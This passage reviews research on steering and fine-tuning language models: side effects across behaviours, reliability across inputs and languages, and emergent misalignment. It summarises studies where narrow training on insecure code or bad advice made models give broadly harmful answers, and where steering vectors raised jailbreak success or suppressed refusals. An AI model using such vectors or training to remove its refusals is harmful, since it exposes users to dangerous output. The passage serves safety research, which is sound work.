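The learned shift is an exception, probably because SteerScope trained it with AxBench's poor recipe. FLAS may also be at a disadvantage, since it had 500 training concepts here, far fewer than it needed to beat prompting in its developers' tests. Better training of these methods could therefore change the result for prompting.

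On the 2B model, weak steering with some vectors raised accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. When the researchers reversed the vectors, the gains disappeared or turned into losses. Because the gains depended on the vectors' direction, they seem to come from a link between the concept and the knowledge that the test requires, rather than from a small disturbance of any kind.

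### Whether equal weights decide the result

SteerScope weights all eleven side effects equally, which few developers would do. A bank, for example, might care far more about harmful requests than about fluency. The researchers therefore drew a million random sets of weights and checked how often prompting remained unbeaten, meaning that no other method at any strength had both a higher concept score and a lower weighted side-effect score.

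| How the weights were drawn | Unbeaten on 2B | Unbeaten on 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 100% | 100% |
| Every set equally likely | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Mostly on a few metrics | 88.6% | 92.1% |

This answers the objection about weights well, but the last row leaves room for exceptions. A developer who cares about only one or two of the tests may find a steering method that beats prompting on both counts.

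Another objection remains after the check, which is that improvements cancel damage because d can be negative. If a vector makes the model refuse 20% more harmful requests and also 20% more harmless ones, the two changes add up to zero under equal weights. The shop would probably notice the extra refusals of harmless requests. If specificity means that other things stay the same, both changes should count against the vector.

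### Measuring links between 67 behaviours

When Braun and colleagues steered summaries towards toxicity, the summaries also became more negative, but steering towards negative sentiment didn't make them more toxic. They studied only four properties and found no other links among them.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, looked for links among 67 behaviours, including thoroughness, concision, taking the initiative and detecting harmful intent. They extracted a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour and kept the vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they were extracted for. They then tested each vector at five strengths on 96 prompts, with four answers per prompt and strength, which produced about 128,000 answers for each of three models. A model judge scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

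The results form a *cross-effect matrix*. The entry M_ij is the average slope of the score for behaviour j as the strength of vector i increases. For example, if answers gain 0.1 points of thoroughness for each unit of strength on the initiative vector, the entry in the initiative row and thoroughness column is 0.1.

In 33% to 50% of the pairs of behaviours, steering one had a statistically significant effect on the other. In those pairs, steering typically changed the other behaviour's score by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of strengths, whereas random vectors changed scores by about 0.007. On Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed only nine.

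Most of the links follow a few patterns. One pattern, which runs from terse to elaborate answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. A vector for initiative therefore also tends to produce longer explanations and fewer concise replies. The shop could easily check for this by comparing the length and detail of answers with and without its adjustment. But roughly half of the significant links remained after Ong and colleagues removed this pattern, so this check alone wouldn't be enough.

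Steering behaviour A often affects behaviour B differently from how steering B affects A. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the behaviour pairs where both were significant.

### Predicting links before steering

Researchers have often compared steering vectors by their cosine similarity, expecting similar vectors to have similar effects. Cosine similarity can't predict links with opposite signs, where steering A increases B but steering B decreases A, because it is the same in both directions. In Ong and colleagues' data, it explained at most 19% of the variation in unseen links, and the best of several variants explained 23%.

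Their own forecast treats the steered behaviour and the affected one differently. It uses

M̂_ij = (W v_i) · r_j

where v_i is the steering vector and r_j is a linear probe that reads behaviour j from hidden states a few layers later. The matrix W estimates how a change at the steered layer looks by the time it reaches the probe. Fitting W and the probes takes only 1,300 to 2,000 ordinary answers from the unsteered model.

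The two effects can have opposite signs, as a small example shows. Let W leave vectors unchanged, and let behaviour A have v = (1, 0) and r = (1, −1), while B has v = (0, 1) and r = (1, 1). Steering A changes B by (1, 0) · (1, 1) = 1, while steering B changes A by (0, 1) · (1, −1) = −1. The two steering vectors are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0, and a developer relying on it would expect that steering one behaviour would not affect the other.

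The table shows how well each method ranked a vector's side effects when the forecast was fitted without using that vector's effects. A correlation of 1 is a perfect ranking. The last row compares the measured matrix with a second measurement on different prompts.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average side effects per vector | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Correlation, cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
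| Correlation, forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Correlation, repeated measurement | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast is more accurate than cosine similarity but much less accurate than repeating the measurement. It did better at predicting whether a behaviour would go up or down. Among the 10% of links it predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, while always guessing the more common direction would be right 50% to 58% of the time. It was worse at finding the largest side effects than a simple list of the behaviours that tend to change no matter which behaviour is steered.

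At this accuracy, a forecast can help a developer choose what to test first but can't replace testing. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. A second model judge agreed closely with the first, but human raters, who didn't know how each answer was produced, reproduced the judge's ordering on only four of 15 main behaviours.

### Links to safety

Links between behaviours matter most when steering a harmless one makes a model easier to misuse. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that vectors for other behaviours raised the success rate of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, by as much as 57%, or lowered it by as much as 50%. It attributes this to overlap between the vectors and the model's refusal directions. However, Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction and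 its effect on refusal. Overlap may still explain some cases, but a low cosine similarity isn't evidence that a vector is safe.

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) measured how steering one behaviour changes others, using 18 sets of test questions. It tested five ways of extracting and applying steering vectors on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The vectors were meant to reduce bias, reduce invented or contradictory claims, or stop the model from refusing harmful requests. The last is an attack, included to see what else changes when refusal fails.

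Efficacy is the share of the possible improvement that a vector achieves, so raising accuracy from 0.6 to 0.8 scores 0.5. For side effects, they use

entanglement = √(average of (score with steering − score without)²)

over all the tests that the vector wasn't meant to affect. Squaring prevents the cancellation in SteerScope's composite. If one test rises by 0.1 and another falls by 0.1, the plain average is 0 and the entanglement is 0.1. The disadvantage is that the measure treats a welcome improvement as if it were harm, so a developer needs to look at the separate scores too.

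Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case, so a developer who checked only reasoning would have missed the larger changes elsewhere. Social behaviours, such as flattering the user or trying to prolong the conversation, changed most, with a fall of 76% in the worst case. Vectors that steered against false claims also shifted the models' agreement with political statements, by up to 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another.

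Siu and colleagues normally discarded any vector that changed next-token probabilities on ordinary prompts by more than a set limit. Without this filter, steering was often more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. They also tried *conditional steering*, which applies the vector only when the prompt's hidden states resemble those of prompts that need it. For refusal, this was as effective as steering without the filter, and entanglement stayed near the filtered level. It worked less well for bias because the test questions were too similar to ordinary prompts, so the vector was applied when it shouldn't have been. When Llama was conditionally steered against making claims that contradict the supplied text, it was still partly willing to answer harmful requests.

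### Whether the links carry over to trained adjustments

These studies of linked traits all used extracted vectors, so the exact links probably don't carry over to a learned shift for the same behaviour. Even two learned shifts for one behaviour can point in quite different directions, and Siu and colleagues found that two extraction methods aimed at the same behaviour affected different things.

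Steering with a trained vector will probably still cause unrequested changes. The model's later layers stay frozen, and they determine how a change in the hidden state affects behaviour. If those layers connect formality with distance, a trained vector that uses this connection to make the text more formal will also make it more distant. Chang and colleagues' LoRA, for instance, did not reduce unrequested changes.

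Training can also link behaviours that extraction from well-matched pairs can keep separate. If the shop's formal examples are also longer and less apologetic than its usual answers, nothing in training stops the model from learning those features too. A cross-effect matrix for learned shifts would show the size of these side effects. Building one would require the same tests that Ong and colleagues ran, plus a training run for each behaviour.

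### Broad misconduct from narrow examples

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer ordinary programming requests with code that had hidden security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but also began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, mention a model that suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question. This spread of harmful behaviour beyond the narrow training task is called *emergent misalignment*. In the original experiments, it was clearest in large models such as GPT-4o and much weaker in Qwen2.5-32B.

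Turner and colleagues then reproduced the effect with small adjustments, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports instead of code. A single rank-one LoRA was enough, so adding one direction in varying amounts can produce the misconduct. These amounts can be large. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which set out to recreate the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B, multiplies the rank-one update by 256 to match the earlier work.

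Kaczér and colleagues measured how often the misconduct appears by training rank-32 LoRAs on Qwen2.5-7B and repeatedly asking each model 24 open-ended questions unrelated to the training data. A model judge counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. The rate was 0.08% before training, 4% after training on insecure code, and between 20% and 26% after training on bad medical, legal or security advice. Most answers were still acceptable, so a developer who tried a dozen questions might have seen nothing wrong.

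The selection argument from earlier may explain this. If the frozen model already represents something like a malicious character, fine-tuning may fit the examples more easily by pushing towards that character than by learning a separate rule about medicine. Soligo and colleagues, as summarised by Kaczér and colleagues, found that general misconduct takes a smaller change to the parameters than narrow misconduct does.

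Other results fit this account. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) trained three LoRAs separately on different harmful data and ranked the parts of the attention sub-layers that contributed most to misalignment. Three of the top five were the same in every model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the hidden states that each question produced before training to partly predict how well aligned its answer would be after training. So the frozen model seems to determine a good deal of where the misconduct appears.

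A smaller adjustment can cause more broad misalignment than a larger one. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on insecure code was most broadly misaligned with a rank-one LoRA. As the rank rose to 64, broad misalignment fell almost to zero, while the model wrote more insecure code. The suggested explanation is that a low rank leaves too little room to learn the narrow skill, so training uses the general misalignment direction already in the model. The pattern doesn't always hold: in smaller models, the rate of broad misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, and in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, training on bad advice produced plenty of misconduct at rank 32.

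### Steering vectors taken from misaligned models

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a vector alone could produce the effect. They trained a LoRA on insecure code, ran the frozen and the trained model on the same 6,000 programming requests, and averaged the difference between their hidden states. They then added this average, at three times its natural size, to a few layers of the frozen model and gave it harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of answers that were both harmful and coherent.

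| Model | Frozen | With the LoRA | Frozen, with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

Vectors from a model trained on secure code produced no comparable increase, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the hidden states in an arbitrary direction. On Gemma and Llama, the vector increased harm even though the LoRA it came from had slightly reduced it. A vector can therefore be unsafe even if the model it came from passed a safety test.

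Cao and colleagues compared a steering vector at three times its natural size with a LoRA at its normal strength, so the comparison doesn't support their conclusion that steering causes more severe misalignment than fine-tuning. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B, only 0.3% of answers were harmful with the vector at its natural size. The rate peaked at 37% at strength 2.5 and fell to zero at 5, where almost none of the text was coherent. A LoRA might also have done more harm at triple strength.

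The tests also measure something slightly different from the original finding. Betley and colleagues' models gave harmful answers to innocent questions, but the questions in these tests asked for harm, so a high rate of harmful answers may mean only that the model has stopped refusing. Dunefsky and Cohan provide better evidence that a vector trained for one kind of misconduct can cause others. In 2025 they trained vectors to make a model write vulnerable code, and Cao and colleagues report that these vectors also led to harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions.

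### Keeping the misconduct from spreading

Bad examples may be hard to spot and remove, since the insecure code contained no comment identifying it as insecure. Researchers have therefore tried to change the training so that bad examples do less harm.

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues proposed *preventative steering*. They extract a vector for an unwanted trait, such as evil, by comparing the model's answers when told to be evil with its answers when told to be helpful. They add this vector to the hidden states during training and remove it afterwards.

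Adding a trait's vector during training can keep the model from learning the trait. Suppose the bad examples fit best when the hidden state has moved 3 units towards "evil". Ordinary training would teach the model to make that shift. If the program adds the 3 units itself, the examples already fit, so gradient descent doesn't need to change the model in that direction. When the program removes the vector after training, the shift returns to 0.

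Kaczér and colleagues compared this with several other remedies:

- A *KL penalty* adds a cost for moving the next-token probabilities away from the original model's. With LoRA this takes little extra memory, because switching the LoRA off gives the original model.
- *Inoculation prompting* tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant, and drops the instruction afterwards.
- *Interleaving* mixes good answers to harmless requests into the training data. The best version chooses answers that deliberately misaligned models find much less likely than the original model does, and leaves out refusals.

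The table averages their results on Qwen2.5-7B over the four kinds of bad data. The middle column shows how often the model still learned the narrow misconduct in its examples, which indicates whether a remedy stops that misconduct from spreading or stops the model from learning it.

| Remedy | Misaligned on general questions | Misaligned on the trained subject | Incoherent on general questions |
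|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Interleaving, chosen answers | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |

Preventative steering almost eliminated the spread, but the model also learned less from its examples. Adding 5% more data, consisting of chosen answers, stopped the spread nearly as well without this loss, though more of the model's answers were incoherent. These are single runs, so the difference between 0.8% and 1.0% means little.

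The KL penalty has a clearer drawback. When it was used, accuracy on algebra problems with swapped symbol meanings stayed at 0% to 1%, compared with 30% to 38% after ordinary training. The penalty did not hold down accuracy on questions in Faroese, so the problem may be limited to tasks where the right answer directly contradicts what the model already predicts.

Preventative steering failed badly under reinforcement learning. On school-level mathematics, ordinary training raised a small model's accuracy from 66% to 91%. Training with the evil vector at strength 1 left accuracy at 66%, and at strength 5 accuracy fell to 38%. This is probably because the vector spoils the model's solutions, so few earn a reward and the model has little to learn from. Interleaving and inoculation prompting did not have this problem.

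### Side effects of the remedy

Steering used to prevent unwanted behaviour can itself have side effects. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) applied preventative steering while training three models on data that taught them to flatter users or make things up. They raised the strength of the preventative vector from 0 to 3 and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

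| Model and data | Answers showing the trait, strength 3 | Harmful compliance, strength 0 | Harmful compliance, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, flattery | 28% | 8% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, flattery | 60% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, flattery | 76% | 48% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, invention | 95% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, invention | 77% | 72% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, invention | 70% | 91% | 6% |

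Preventative steering only partly suppressed the trait, which the trained models showed in 89% to 100% of cases without it. The vector against invention changed compliance with harmful requests far more than it changed invention. Over the same range, general knowledge scores moved by at most about two points and the text stayed coherent, so the usual tests of general damage would have missed the change in compliance.

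The tests of refusal also disagreed. On the larger Qwen model, the vector against flattery left compliance unchanged on the test in the table but raised it from 42% to 59% on another set of unsafe requests. A developer who ran only the first test would have missed this increase.

Most of these apparent improvements may be repairs of damage caused by the fine-tuning. Training on invented facts seems to have weakened refusal by itself, since compliance with harmful requests was 61% to 91% before any steering, and the preventative vector may have blocked that damage along with some of the invention. Tang and colleagues didn't measure harmful compliance in the original models, or check whether the steered models had begun refusing harmless requests, so a fall to 4% could mean that steering restored a model's earlier refusal behaviour or made it refuse too readily.

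## Whether the effect holds on every input

An adjustment can raise the average score by the right amount, with few side effects, and still fail on particular inputs. For a question x and a fixed strength λ, its effect is

e(x) = s(λ, x) − s(0, x)

where s is the average score of many answers. The adjustment is reliable if e(x) stays close to the intended value when the question, the conditions or the training run changes.

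Suppose the shop tests a formality adjustment on ten questions. Formality rises by 2 points on eight of them and falls by 3 on the other two, so the average effect is

(8 × 2 − 2 × 3) / 10 = 1

The shop's adjustment has the same average effect as one that adds exactly 1 point on every question, but it moves one question in five the wrong way. If both of those questions are complaints, the customers who most need a careful answer may get the most casual one. To detect this, the shop has to check the share of inputs with a negative e(x) as well as the average.

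The shop also needs to tell real failures from chance, since two answers to the same question can differ in formality even when the adjustment stays the same. Researchers can average many answers per question, or avoid the problem by reading the model's probabilities directly.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

The first systematic study of this variation used probabilities. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, extracted difference-of-means vectors for 40 behaviours, such as seeking power or flattering the user. They worked mainly with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Each test question has two options, and only one of them shows the behaviour. For each question they measured

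m = log [ P(option with the behaviour) / P(other option) ]

at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line is the question's *steerability*. A negative slope means that the vector makes the behaviour less likely on that question, and Tan and colleagues call such questions *anti-steerable*.

Every behaviour had some anti-steerable questions, and for several behaviours they made up almost half. Questions for behaviours that were hard to steer often fell into two separate clusters, and steering sometimes moved the answers in one cluster in the wrong direction. An average slope near zero can therefore result from large effects that cancel out.

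Part of the variation came from the labels on the options. Tan and colleagues randomised whether the wanted answer was "A" or "B", or "Yes" or "No", and balanced the training examples. Many vectors still worked better when the wanted answer had one particular label, and the favoured label differed between behaviours. This explained a large part of the variation for some behaviours, but most of it remained unexplained for others. The shop's answers have no such labels, but the effect of steering could similarly depend on something else, such as the length of the customer's message.

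Changing the model may not help much with a behaviour that is hard to steer, because the ranking of behaviours by steerability was similar on Llama and Qwen (correlation 0.77). The vectors also mostly kept working, though on average less well, when Tan and colleagues added a sentence encouraging or discouraging the behaviour to the prompt. Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompts tended to stay easy (correlation 0.89 on Llama and 0.69 on Qwen). Vectors transferred somewhat better between two prompts if the frozen model already behaved similarly under both. This is inconvenient because developers often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

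### What predicts the failures

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis, looked for properties of the training examples that predict these failures. Braun tested 36 of the same behaviours on Llama-2-7B-Chat, extracting each vector from 250 pairs of examples and testing it on 500 questions at strength 1. Steering shifted the model the wrong way on about a third of all questions, and on 3% to 50% of them depending on the behaviour.

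The first predictor is *directional agreement*. Each pair of examples gives a difference between two hidden states, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the differences and the steering vector. Gröger and colleagues applied the same calculation to the changes made by fine-tuning. For behaviours with higher agreement, steering had a larger average effect and backfired on fewer questions.

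Braun's length measurements indicate roughly how large this gap is. The individual differences were about twice as long as their average for the easiest behaviours and more than four times as long for the hardest. When all the differences have the same length, this ratio is 1 divided by the average cosine. The lengths varied fairly little, so the ratios correspond to average cosines of roughly 0.5 for the easiest behaviours and less than 0.25 for the hardest.

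Differences that point in different directions also cancel out and leave a shorter vector, which pushes the hidden state less at strength 1. This explains part of the link between agreement and average effect. The link between agreement and the share of questions that steering moves the wrong way is better evidence, because shortening a vector shrinks its effect without reversing it.

The second predictor is how well the vector's direction separates examples with the behaviour from examples without it. Braun projects both groups of hidden states onto that direction and computes

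d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

where the μ's are the averages of the two groups and the σ's are their standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4. With standard deviations of 2, it is only 1, and the groups overlap heavily. Vectors with a higher d′ were more reliable. A developer can compute both predictors before steering anything, which makes them useful for deciding which behaviours to test most thoroughly.

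Braun suggests that steering is unreliable for behaviours the model doesn't represent along a single direction, because no constant shift can produce them well. He didn't measure this non-linearity, but one of his results supports the explanation. He compared seven ways of writing the training prompts, some with instructions or worked examples, and none was clearly better. The resulting vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cos similarities as low as 0.07, yet each moved between 29% and 43% of questions the wrong way.

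Braun also found that other directions separated the two groups with little or no overlap, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence for or against his explanation, because he fitted these directions to 1,000 hidden states of 4,096 numbers each and measured the separation on the same 1,000. A separating direction almost always exists for so few points in so many dimensions.

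Behaviours that were hard to steer with one of the seven kinds of vector were mostly hard to steer with the others. The questions on which steering failed varied much more between kinds, and for some pairs of prompt styles the effects on individual questions were negatively correlated. A developer who extracts a new vector to fix the failures on one list of questions may therefore create failures on others, and should repeat the whole test.

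### From extracted vectors to trained adjustments

Both studies tested extracted vectors on questions with two fixed answers, so we can't infer from their figures how often a LoRA or a learned shift would fail on free text. Because gradient training takes account of the model's output, we might expect trained adjustments to steer the model the wrong way on fewer inputs, at least for questions like those in training. But a learned shift is still the same for every input, so it too may fail when a behaviour needs different changes for different inputs.

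Braun suggests that difficult behaviours need more flexible adjustments, such as ones of higher rank, but greater flexibility doesn't always help. When *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) raised the rank of ReFT from 1 to 4, average accuracy over ten tasks rose from 76.8% to 80.8% on one model and fell from 84.9% to 67.0% on another. These averages don't measure whether the higher rank made the effect more even across inputs.

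There is some evidence that a LoRA steers more consistently than a single constant vector extracted from it. When Wang and colleagues extracted such a vector from a trained LoRA, it matched the LoRA at early layers but gave more variable results and generalised less well. Still, many LoRA answers scored 0 on AxBench, so we can't assume that training makes the effect hold on every input.

### The same adjustment in another language

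A shop with foreign customers needs its adjustment to work in languages that its training examples don't cover. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* includes a SteerScope test of this, with 50 concepts and matching questions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Each method keeps the one strength that worked best in English. The measure is

retention = (average gain in the other four languages) / (gain in English)

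where the gain is the increase in AxBench's overall score over the unsteered model in the same language. For example, HyperSteer gained 0.58 in English and 0.34 in the other languages on the 2B model, so its retention is 0.57.

The table gives retention on both Gemma-2 models. The last three columns are for the 2B model, with the English figure first and the average for the other languages second.

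| Method | Retention, 2B | Retention, 9B | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| LoRA | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| LoReFT | 0.79 | 0.80 | 1.21 / 1.09 | 0.42 / 0.57 | 0.04 / 0.10 |
| HyperSteer | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.34 / 0.72 | 0.16 / 0.45 |
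| Vector trained with RePS | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.48 / 0.82 | 0.17 / 0.43 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |
| FLAS | 0.43 | 0.70 | 1.06 / 0.47 | 0.67 / 0.57 | 0.15 / 0.28 |

With most methods, the concept appeared about as often in the other languages as in English, but the answers became less relevant and less fluent. HyperSteer's gain in concept score, for instance, hardly changed, but its loss of relevance doubled and its loss of fluency nearly tripled. A developer who checked only for the intended behaviour would think HyperSteer worked equally well in every language. FLAS was the exception on the 2B model, where its gain in concept score fell by more than half.

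Prompting has much less of an advantage on the 9B model, where LoRA nearly matched it and A-PSR did slightly better. Some of the lost retention may come from using a fixed strength, which could be too high or too low for another language. The comparison is still realistic, because a shop is unlikely to choose a separate strength for each language.

Because retention is a ratio, a weak method can also score high. The highest value on the 9B model was 1.23, for a linear probe used as a steering vector, but its gain in English was only 0.21, compared with 1.03 for prompting. Retention is also averaged over four languages, so a method that kept its full effect in three of them and only a fifth in the fourth would still score 0.8. The shop should therefore look at each language separately.

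### Other training examples and other training runs

An adjustment also depends on the examples used to train it. SteerScope's full training set, like AxBench's, has 144 examples per concept. SteerScope also trained each method on 6, 12, 36 and 72 examples and measured how much of the gain from the full set remained. HyperSteer and the difference of means kept a relatively large share of the gain with a few examples, while A-PSR, FLAS, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more. More examples didn't always give a better result.

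The next table combines two of SteerScope's experiments on the 9B model to give a rough idea of the differences. The first column comes from a test with 24 training examples per concept, and the second from the English part of the language test, which used all 144. The test questions and some of the concepts differed, so small differences between the columns mean little.

| Method | Gain with 24 examples | Gain with 144 examples |
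|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 0.91 | 1.18 |
| HyperSteer | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| LoReFT | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Difference of means | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| FLAS | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | 0.09 | 0.69 |

With 144 examples, FLAS and LoRA perform similarly to several other methods, but with 24 they hardly work. HyperSteer has an advantage in this comparison because it trains one network on all the concepts together and so can learn from far more than 24 examples. That can't be the whole explanation, since FLAS also shares one network between concepts.

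In the test with 24 examples, the researchers measured how much the choice of examples matters. They drew five different sets of 24, trained on each, and calculated the standard deviation of the gain for each concept. On the 2B model, LoRA had an average gain of 0.39 and a typical standard deviation of 0.10. LoReFT had 0.53 and 0.12, and HyperSteer had 0.25 and 0.09. So if the shop trained a LoRA on another 24 examples of equal quality, the gain could easily be a quarter higher or lower.

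Some of that spread comes from chance variation in the generated answers. A control vector made from randomly mixed examples, which should have no consistent effect, still had a standard deviation of 0.03. Methods with almost no effect also had low standard deviations. FLAS, for example, had an average gain of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A small spread is therefore desirable only when the average gain is large.

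All five runs started from the same random seed, so they don't show what would happen if a developer repeated training on the same examples. Earlier evidence suggests that results can vary between runs. In the experiments by Gröger and colleagues, two runs of the same method disagreed on about one in six of the questions where training helped, and the direction of Wang and colleagues' vectors depended on the seed. A developer should therefore test the exact adjustment that users will get, rather than rely on results from an earlier run or from the best of several.

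### One strength under changed conditions

Developers often choose the best strength for each test, which users can't do. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) choose one strength for each method on separate data and keep it fixed. They then test whether the vector works on ordinary questions, whether the model keeps its general abilities, and whether the effect survives changed conditions. They compare four kinds of extracted vector on eight behaviours, again with multiple-choice questions.

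To pass the first test, a vector has to bring the average probability of the wanted answer to at least 0.70 and raise it by at least 0.15. It must also increase accuracy by 0.05 and keep its variation across questions below a limit. The second test allows accuracy on general benchmarks to fall by at most 0.02. For the third, Ding and colleagues divide the probability of the wanted answer under each changed condition by its normal value, and the lowest ratio must be at least 0.80.

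They report the results of all three tests for refusal, using two kinds of vector on four models. None of the eight combinations passed the first test. All missed one of the two probability thresholds, so they would have failed even without the limit on variation. Four passed the second test, and one passed the third.

Relabelling the answer options from letters to digits lowered the probability of the wanted answer from 0.83 to 0.68 for one vector on Llama-2-7B-Chat, in a test about invented facts. For most other combinations of vector, model and test, it changed the probability by 0.06 or less. Telling the model that it was taking part in an evaluation of steering vectors lowered some scores and raised others. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, for example, it raised the refusal score from 0.75 to 0.86 with one vector and to 0.88 with the other.

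The harshest condition was writing the question in Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and symbols. The table shows the probability of the desired answer for the difference-of-means refusal vectors.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, question in Base64 | Ratio of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
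| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

Ding and colleagues take the fall as evidence that steering is fragile. But random guessing between two options would also give a probability near 0.5, and these small models probably couldn't decode the encoded questions. If so, they wouldn't have answered as intended with or without a vector.

The formula also gives a higher ratio to vectors that start with a low score, because every model ends up near 0.5. Gemma-7B, the only model to pass, had the lowest steered probability of all eight combinations. SteerScope's retention avoids this problem because it subtracts the unsteered score in each language. *FaithSteer-BENCH* is most useful for its rule of fixing the strength in advance. Its results on ordinary questions are better evidence of unreliable steering than its results under Base64.

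### Long answers, conversations and tasks with many steps

Most of the tests so far involve one short answer. In a longer text, the effect of an adjustment may fade as the text grows, or it may build up because later tokens attend to the adjusted ones and also receive the adjustment themselves.

The effect can last within a single answer. *VERS* (2026) steers a model that reasons at length before answering, adding a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks so that the model expresses less doubt. The vector removed 99% to 100% of the detected doubt at every position, up to the 50th paragraph, and the text became less repetitive. A random vector of the same length at the same places didn't have this effect. The researchers detected doubt by searching for certain English expressions, so they could have missed doubt expressed in other words. The vector also changed only a few tokens, and *VERS* cites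 other work in which changing every token made the output incoherent after a few turns.

Steering seems to be harder in conversations. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested steering toward five AxBench concepts over 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, using settings chosen on the first turn. With difference-of-means vectors, the share of replies that were fluent and contained the concept fell from 36% to 10% because the model got stuck repeating itself. The share fell from 93% to 80% with the paper's own method, which also extracts its adjustment from hidden states, and from 91% to 71% with an instruction in the system prompt.

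The paper's method declined because its replies became less fluent, while the share containing the concept rose from 95% to 98%. The prompt declined because its replies contained the concept less often, though they stayed fluent. If the shop cares most about formality, it might accept less fluent replies, but customers are more likely to notice garbled text than a casual phrase. Five concepts on one model are too few to settle which approach lasts longer in general.

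How long the effect lasts can depend heavily on training. *DIAL* (2026) trains a module that steers the hidden state at every token, using single answers as examples. Over turns 2 to 10 of a conversation, its overall score was 0.65 lower than when the same requests stood alone, and by turn 10 the score had fallen to 0.75. When half the training requests included earlier turns of conversation, the score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout. So the drift was at least partly due to training on short texts, and steering every token doesn't inevitably cause it.

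The same training did not solve the problem for a LoRA version that takes the wanted concept from a line in the prompt. When that line appeared only in the first turn, the model lost the concept from the second turn onward and scored 0.12 by the tenth. An adjustment that depends on an instruction in the context can therefore lose its effect as the conversation continues, even though the LoRA acts on every token.

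A developer testing a steered model in conversation should measure repetition as well as the intended behaviour. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) does this by counting sentences and four-word sequences that resemble or repeat something from an earlier turn. It also counts them for the unsteered model, because any conversation becomes more repetitive as it gets longer.

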